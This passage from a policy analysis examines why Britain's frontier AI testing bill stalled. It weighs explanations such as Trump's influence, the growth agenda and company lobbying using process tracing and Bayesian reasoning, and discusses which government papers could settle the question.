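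The most important difference is in coverage. The short bill would have required testing a model because of how powerful it was, whereas the clause makes a developer a critical supplier because an essential service uses its model, which normally happens after release. The clause would therefore be an awkward way to guarantee that AISI saw a dangerous model before the public did. Narayan's statement praised AISI at length but did not propose giving it the legal independence that Peter Kyle had promised.

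On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report that still listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to halt their release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee early access, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. The clause was not yet law, so the committee could have thought it helpful and still listed the gaps. But the committee was asking for much more than the clause, a month-old amendment to a cyber bill, would provide.

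The timing of the clause gives some support to the idea that ministers had been waiting for Washington. They tabled it ten days after Trump's task force announced that developers must report incidents, and eight days after the Telegraph reported that AISI had regained its access. However, Howse's report shows that ministers were considering AI powers in early September, and the same Telegraph story said amendments were coming. Attacks by AI agents also gave ministers a reason to act whatever Washington did.

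The clause is harder to reconcile with the claim that British ministers would not legislate against Washington's wishes. If Smith is right about its scope, ministers sought powers over American developers within days of regaining early access to American models. That was odd timing if they were mainly afraid of upsetting the White House. They may have expected a clause about protecting power stations to attract less attention than a frontier AI bill.

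### An agreement in 2027 instead of a law

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the Commons select committees, that AI was nearing a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He had also asked AISI to publish a letter it had sent him. In the letter, AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Days earlier a cyber attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools.

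His main proposal was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hoped to see signed at a summit in November 2027, during Britain's G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for it. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should be kept from people who would misuse it.

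Independent checking is close to what the short bill would have required. But Burnham was asking for international agreement on the principle two years after Kyle had promised to put it into British law. His domestic measures were a Cabinet committee on AI, more money for testing and cyber defence, and the cyber security bill, which his office promised to pass. His office did not mention a frontier AI bill in its account. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help evaluating their models, so testing would remain voluntary.

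The choice of the G20 can be read as deference, since the United States is a member and Britain could not get the agreement it wanted without Trump, whereas it could pass its own law without American consent. But Burnham was campaigning publicly for international guardrails two months after Trump had ridiculed them, which a prime minister would not do if his priority were avoiding friction. He also had a practical reason to seek an international agreement, because most of the companies building the most advanced models are based in America and China, beyond the reach of British regulators.

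Burnham's preference for the G20 doesn't explain why he would not legislate at home before the summit. A government can pursue both an international agreement and a domestic law, as the business committee recommended. The summit was also a year away, and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

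### Reynolds and the fear of losing access

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that a law could backfire if Britain took a legal step and as a result "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that Reynolds opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, according to Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

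Officials had a related worry that creating a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. They were thinking of the unreleased versions that AISI tests, whereas Reynolds appears to have meant the models that British businesses and public services use.

The September episode makes both fears more believable, since it showed that access could disappear at short notice. But Britain had no frontier AI law when AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, so not having one didn't prevent the loss. The episode is better evidence for Reynolds's claim that Britain depends on American models than for his claim that a law would make things worse.

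As a warning about regulation, Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no law on frontier models and still had more than half as many delays as the EU, which did, so something else must have caused many of them. The EU's AI Act might have added roughly four percentage points at most, and other EU laws could explain part of that gap. A delay is also much less serious than the loss of access that Reynolds described.

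Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's position also differed from that of the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, who had said that week that testing before release should become the norm. OpenAI and Anthropic had told MPs in October that they wanted regulation, which made it harder to identify companies that would withdraw their models in protest.

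Reynolds did not say who would cut Britain off. He could have meant that developers might decide a small market wasn't worth the trouble, which fits the explanation based on company lobbying and the growth agenda, or that the White House might tell them to stay away, which fits the Trump explanation. He talked about competition between America and China, which perhaps points towards governments.

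### From a fear in 2026 to a motive in 2025

Reynolds's remark is the closest any minister is known to have come to saying that American reactions were an obstacle to a testing law. He was better placed to know than Burnham, because he had been business secretary in early 2025, when the short bill missed its dates and Britain was seeking a trade deal with Trump. The remark may reflect what ministers had thought all along, but it is not enough to establish that.

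But by December 2026 his fear had much stronger grounds than it would have had in February 2025. Washington had shown that it could interrupt AISI's access, and the models had become more valuable to the government itself. Narayan told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in software across 18 departments, so losing the best models would have left Britain more exposed to attack. The Guardian's source in February 2025 was also worried about investment, and a minister could fear losing that without imagining that the companies would stop selling to British customers.

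The absence of a bill after October is not strong evidence against the Trump explanation either. Reynolds's interview came only eight weeks after the Telegraph's report, less time than the government had allowed for its copyright consultation. Even an enthusiastic minister could hardly have consulted on a bill and introduced it that quickly. But Burnham's ministers could have announced a consultation, and they had more reason to do so than Starmer's had in 2025, because AISI was warning of a loss of control and two leading developers were asking for rules. Reynolds instead rejected the short bill's main measure, so by December lack of time was no longer the only obstacle.

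## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Nearly all the public evidence about the frontier AI bill fits more than one explanation for its delay. Political scientists often face this problem when explaining a single event, and many use a method called process tracing. They work out what evidence each explanation should have left if it were true, then look for evidence that only one explanation predicts. Applied to the bill, this method shows how much depends on one anonymous source and which unpublished government papers would be most useful.

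### Four tests

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests for evidence about a single case. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* sorts them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

"Straw in the wind" evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient to confirm an explanation. For example, Peter Kyle's renaming of AISI in February 2025 makes it slightly more likely that ministers were thinking about American opinion. But they could have changed the name for other reasons, or kept it even if they cared about American opinion.

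An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove it. Timing is one such test, since Trump can explain a missed date only if ministers could still have met it when he began to influence them. The Trump explanation very probably fails this test for the Christmas 2024 target, which was already close to impossible in mid-October. It passes for the summer of 2025, but so do the explanations based on the growth agenda and company lobbying.

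A "smoking gun" is evidence that is sufficient to confirm an explanation but not necessary for it to be true. An example would be a note from February 2025 in which Downing Street told DSIT to hold back its consultation until Keir Starmer had met Trump. Such a note would come close to proving that Trump was a reason for the delay. Nobody has published one, but its absence is only weak evidence against this explanation, because Downing Street could have given the instruction by phone.

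A "doubly decisive" test, one that is both necessary and sufficient, would take a complete record of the decision on the bill, and evidence that good is rare for any political decision. If the record contained a finished consultation paper, agreement from every other department, and a refusal from Downing Street with Washington's reaction as the only stated reason, the rival explanations would be unnecessary. The Trump explanation would be very hard to believe if an equally complete record never mentioned Washington.

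The smoking gun would establish only that Trump was one of the reasons for the delay. The complete record could also support the stronger claim that the bill would have gone ahead if not for him, because it would show that nothing else was delaying it.

### What each explanation predicts

*Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) argues that researchers don't need these four categories, because evidence can support an explanation more or less strongly. Fairfield and Charman would ask how probable the evidence is under each explanation. They also say an explanation must be compared with specific rivals, and give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is quite likely to be there if the suspect's bitter ex-spouse committed the murder and framed him, but unlikely if the murderer was a stranger. "He didn't do it" covers both possibilities,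 so nobody can say how probable the glove is if he is innocent.

"It wasn't Trump" also covers several explanations, and the same evidence can be more likely under one than another. The Guardian's source said ministers were afraid of making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Someone in Labour would be quite likely to say that if the growth agenda had stopped the bill, but much less likely if DSIT had simply failed to write one.

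| Explanation | Timing | Internal papers | Content of drafts | Once the pressure eases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Work stalls after his election or inauguration | Advice on how Washington would react | Largely finished, then shelved or rewritten to spare American firms | Bill returns when ministers stop expecting trouble from Washington |
| Growth agenda | Work stalls as growth forecasts worsen | Treasury objections, estimates of lost investment | Duties become lighter | Bill returns if growth recovers or ministers decide that rules attract investment |
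| Company lobbying | Changes follow meetings and letters | Company arguments repeated in officials' advice | The clauses that companies disliked change | Bill returns when companies ask for a law |
| Difference from the EU | Changes follow events in Brussels | Comparisons with the AI Act | Drafters avoid EU terms and thresholds | Bill returns when it no longer makes Britain look like the EU |
| Slow drafting, crowded Parliament | Dates slip throughout, including before November 2024 | Unanswered policy questions, failed bids for time | Incomplete | Bill appears once it is ready and a new session has room |

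The timing column is of limited use, because Trump returned to office just as ministers were becoming more worried about growth. Drafts of the bill would be better evidence. A nearly complete set of clauses from January 2025 would almost rule out slow drafting, while a few pages of headings from that date would make it the most likely explanation.

Outsiders can already see what ministers did after each pressure eased, but two of the pressures eased in the same week. The Telegraph reported on 11 October 2026 that Washington had restored AISI's access to new models, and two days later OpenAI and Anthropic urged MPs to regulate AI. If ministers had revived the bill that winter, nobody could have told which change had persuaded them. But Jonathan Reynolds rejected a testing law in December, as Constantin reported. Even that rejection is hard to interpret, because on Smith's reading the October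 clause in the cyber security bill would give ministers some of the same powers.

The five explanations also overlap, whereas Fairfield and Charman prefer rivals that cannot both be true. They suggest dividing overlapping explanations by degree. For example, they split the possible motives of a president who breaks a promise to protect domestic industry into five, ranging from mainly the voters' interest to mainly the president's own. One could split the explanations for the bill's delay in the same way, from mainly fear of Washington to mainly fear of losing investment. It would be hard to say exactly where "mainly" ends and "both" begins, a difficulty they admit in their own example.

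### A worked example

A simpler approach is to ask whether the short bill would have appeared by summer 2025 if the Democrats had beaten Trump in November 2024, or would have been delayed anyway.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the effect of each piece of evidence on the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if Trump made the difference, divided by its probability if the bill would have been delayed anyway. A ratio above 1 favours the first explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours the second. The ratios below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a reasonable person could choose others.

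| Evidence | Ratio | Reason for the ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | No reason to favour either claim | 1 |
| The Guardian's anonymous report | 3 | Insiders are more likely to blame Trump if he made the difference | 3 |
| Patrick Vallance's non-answer to MPs | 1.2 | A plain "no" would have been slightly easier to give if Trump had made no difference | 3.6 |
| Slippage before Trump took office | 1/2 | A bill that is already late is more likely to miss its next date anyway | 1.8 |
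| No bill by December 2026 | 2/3 | Ministers should have shown more interest as Washington relented if Trump had been the obstacle | 1.2 |

Odds of 1.2 to 1 equal a probability of 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 55 per cent, that the bill would have appeared without Trump. If the anonymous report gets a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the final odds fall to 0.6 to 1, a probability of about 38 per cent. The other three ratios multiply to 0.4, so the odds return to even only if the report's ratio is 2.5.

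There is a good argument for the lower figure. A source could truthfully have told the Guardian that ministers were nervous about Trump even if they also had no bill ready. The report is therefore better evidence that ministers were thinking about Trump than that he changed the outcome. The argument for the higher figure is that a bill delayed for ordinary reasons would be less likely to produce a story about Trump.

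The starting odds matter just as much. Fairfield and Charman recommend even odds as one way to avoid favouring either side, but also suggest repeating the calculation from different starting points. Someone who thinks new governments usually miss their dates for contested bills might start at odds of 1 to 2. Even with a ratio of 3 for the report, that person would finish at a probability of 0.6.

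Fairfield and Charman warn that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is quite arbitrary, and other scholars have questioned whether the results are worth the effort. *Understanding Bayesianism* replies to such doubts and takes a much more positive view. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, thinks the logic helps even researchers who would rather not use numbers. That seems right for the bill. The 55 per cent figure means very little by itself, but the calculation can help two people who disagree see that their dispute is about how far to trust one source.

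### Counting the same source twice

By the summer of 2025 many outlets had linked the delay to Trump, but their reports should not all count as separate evidence. If the Guardian's February article, City AM's version of it and the Guardian's June article each got a ratio of 3, together they would multiply the odds by 27 instead of 3. The final odds in the example would rise from 1.2 to 10.8, a probability of about 92 per cent, even though nobody had learned anything new about ministers' motives.

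Fairfield and Charman stress that the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence must take account of the evidence already counted. Once the Guardian had published its exclusive, other outlets were going to repeat it whether it was true or false, so City AM's article gets a ratio of about 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The same goes for the headline on Jackson's March article. Chi Onwurah's suspicion, which Jackson also reported, perhaps deserves a ratio slightly above 1, but she could have read the Guardian's story too.

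A report from a second newspaper with its own source inside DSIT or Downing Street would add evidence that the bill was delayed to accommodate the Trump administration. It would add much less than the first report if both sources had heard the Trump explanation from the same adviser.

The worked example may contain a milder form of the same error. The early slippage and the bill's absence in 2026 could both have happened because ministers never gave the bill much priority. The absence is therefore less informative once the slippage has been counted, and its ratio should move from 2/3 towards 1. At 1, the final odds would be 1.8 to 1, a probability of about 64 per cent.

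### The papers that would decide it

Officials who need a decision from a minister usually send a written submission that sets out the options and recommends one, and the minister's private office records the reply. The most valuable submissions would be those that DSIT officials sent Kyle between 13 January 2025, when the government promised a spring consultation, and 24 February, when the Guardian reported the delay. If they advised him to publish and he refused, his reply might give the reason. If they told him that the proposals weren't ready, that would greatly strengthen the claim that the bill would have been delayed anyway.

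Before publishing a consultation on a contested subject, a minister normally writes to colleagues on a Cabinet committee to ask for their agreement. The replies to Kyle's letter would show whether the Treasury, the Foreign Office or Downing Street objected, and on what grounds. If he never wrote one, the plan stalled in his own department before anyone else could block it.

Departments also bid for parliamentary time before each session and have to explain how ready their bills are. These bids would be the best test of whether the AI bill was delayed because Parliament was too busy. A decision by the business managers to turn down a bid from DSIT would support that explanation, but it would be wrong if DSIT never asked for time.

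Dated drafts would show whether the version of the bill that the Guardian's source mentioned was a legal text or a policy outline, and whether officials ever got beyond the two aims that the Tony Blair Institute described (binding commitments and an independent AISI). A testing clause that became weaker soon after a developer complained about it would be strong evidence of lobbying.

Reports from the British embassy in Washington would be the best evidence on whether ministers delayed the bill because they expected American objections, especially if they could be compared with earlier reports. Feryal Clark told Parliament on 30 July 2024 that the government saw a need to discuss its approach to AI regulation with the United States, according to Parallel Parliament, so there may be notes of such talks from Biden's last months in office. If American officials were relaxed about a British law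 that autumn and hostile by February, Trump's return made a real difference. If they already had doubts under Biden, it changed less than the Guardian's headline suggests.

### Requests people have already made

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a British public body for its records. Nobody is publicly known to have asked for drafts of the frontier AI bill or for advice to ministers about its timing, but this is weak evidence that nobody has, because many requests and replies never appear online.

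The closest known request, from April 2025, was for DSIT papers about Kyle's meetings with technology companies and others in the summer of 2024. One meeting was a round table on AI regulation on 14 August, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft attended alongside regulators and researchers. In its *Response* (2025), sent eight weeks after the request, DSIT agreed to release some of the information and withheld the rest. DSIT's *FOI2025-00300* lists the briefing that officials prepared for the round table but no record of the discussion, so the public cannot learn from these documents what the companies told Kyle about regulation.

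DSIT's reply cites harm to relations with another country as one of its reasons for withholding information. This is weak evidence that the bill was delayed to accommodate the Trump administration, because the department named neither the country nor the papers concerned, and all the meetings took place before Trump's election.

Other requests have produced evidence about company access. *Revealed*, an investigation by the campaigning news site Democracy for Sale, describes notes of Kyle's meeting with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 24 July 2024. Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on AI, including legislation. A company that the bill would have covered had therefore agreed to advise on AI legislation less than three weeks after Labour took office. Any later comments by Hassabis on the bill would be excellent evidence on lobbying, but officials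 heavily redacted many of the documents that the site obtained.

Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) draws on redacted papers about meetings in the most important period. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, met Kyle on 6 January and 21 March 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Kyle on 10 February, the day before Vallance told MPs that there was no bill. The reported subjects were AI's energy demand and the international AI summits.

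These requests are all about meetings with outsiders, probably because departments publish lists of such meetings, which show requesters exactly what to ask for. Departments publish no equivalent list of submissions or Cabinet letters. Evidence of lobbying will therefore tend to come out sooner than evidence of worry about Washington, regardless of which mattered more to ministers.

Written questions in Parliament have been no more informative. In January 2026 a questioner asked whether ministers had received representations from AI companies about the bill's content or timing. Kanishka Narayan replied that the government engaged with a wide range of groups, including AI companies, and referred to its published details of meetings (Parallel Parliament). Asked about the bill's timetable a week later, he said that the government "does not speculate on legislation" for future sessions (Parallel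 Parliament). Witnesses have pointed out to a House of Commons committee that MPs cannot appeal against an uninformative answer, as people can when an information request fails.

### What stands in the way

The main obstacle to obtaining submissions, Cabinet letters and drafts is section 35 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts information about the formulation of government policy and communications between ministers. Even when the exemption applies, a department must weigh the public interest in releasing the information against the public interest in withholding it. In June 2025 DSIT argued that its discussions on AI were still in progress, and that officials and companies needed a "safe space" to explore options.

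That argument should weaken once a policy is finished, but ministers have never said that they have abandoned the bill. While they decline to rule out legislation, officials can say that the policy is still developing, so the government's vagueness about the bill also helps to keep its papers private. A requester could reply that the short bill of 2024 ended when Kyle replaced it with a wider plan. But DSIT has interpreted "ongoing" broadly before, using section 35 in July 2024 to withhold papers from a June 2022 meeting about another technology bill.

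Officials could withhold embassy reports under section 27, which protects relations with other countries and information other governments supplied in confidence. This exemption is also subject to a public interest test, but officials could make a strong case for using it here, because a document showing that Britain delayed a law out of fear of Trump would embarrass both governments while they were still negotiating over trade.

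Requesters can improve their chances by asking for fewer records. In *Response*, DSIT refused a broad request for records of ministers' conversations with AI chatbots because the search would have exceeded the £600 cost limit. But when someone asked only for Kyle's ChatGPT history, the department released it within a month, according to DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025). A request for one submission, or for a Cabinet letter about the AI consultation sent between two given dates, would at least avoid the cost limit.

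A freedom of information request could still take a long time. Departments have 20 working days to reply, and in February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, found that DSIT had missed the deadline in another case (ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)). DSIT was abolished that July, so a requester must also work out which department now holds the papers.

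The American records are no easier to get. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme. The office had reached an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for records. The same White House office reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI, so it is unlikely to release papers about Britain more readily.

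Without a successful request, papers from early 2025 would normally stay closed until 2045, because government departments are supposed to transfer records selected for preservation to the National Archives by the time they are 20 years old. The exemption for policy formulation expires at that age, but the one for international relations does not. Historians could therefore read Kyle's exchanges with the Treasury while the embassy's reports stayed closed, and might underestimate Washington's influence.

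MPs could get the bill's papers published faster by passing an order for them, as the Commons did in 2026 to force the release of the Mandelson papers. But Labour has a majority, so its MPs would have to vote to expose their own party's ministers. The government also left diplomatic telegrams out of the Mandelson release, so the embassy's advice might stay unpublished even if an order passed.

Memoirs may appear before the archives open. Former ministers are supposed to wait 15 years before describing confidential discussions with colleagues, and to show their manuscripts to the Cabinet Secretary first, but many publish earlier. Kyle would be the most useful witness, though he would have reasons to slant his account. He might blame Trump to avoid admitting that he had no bill, or deny any American influence to protect his reputation for independence. A dated document that supported his account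 would be stronger evidence than the account itself.

Select committees can question former ministers now. By convention, civil servants don't tell MPs what they advised, so the best witnesses would be Kyle and whoever dealt with his requests in Downing Street. Committee members have mostly asked when the bill would arrive or why the policy changed, and ministers have easily deflected both questions. It would be harder to deflect questions about whether Kyle sought his colleagues' agreement to the spring consultation, on what date, and who refused.
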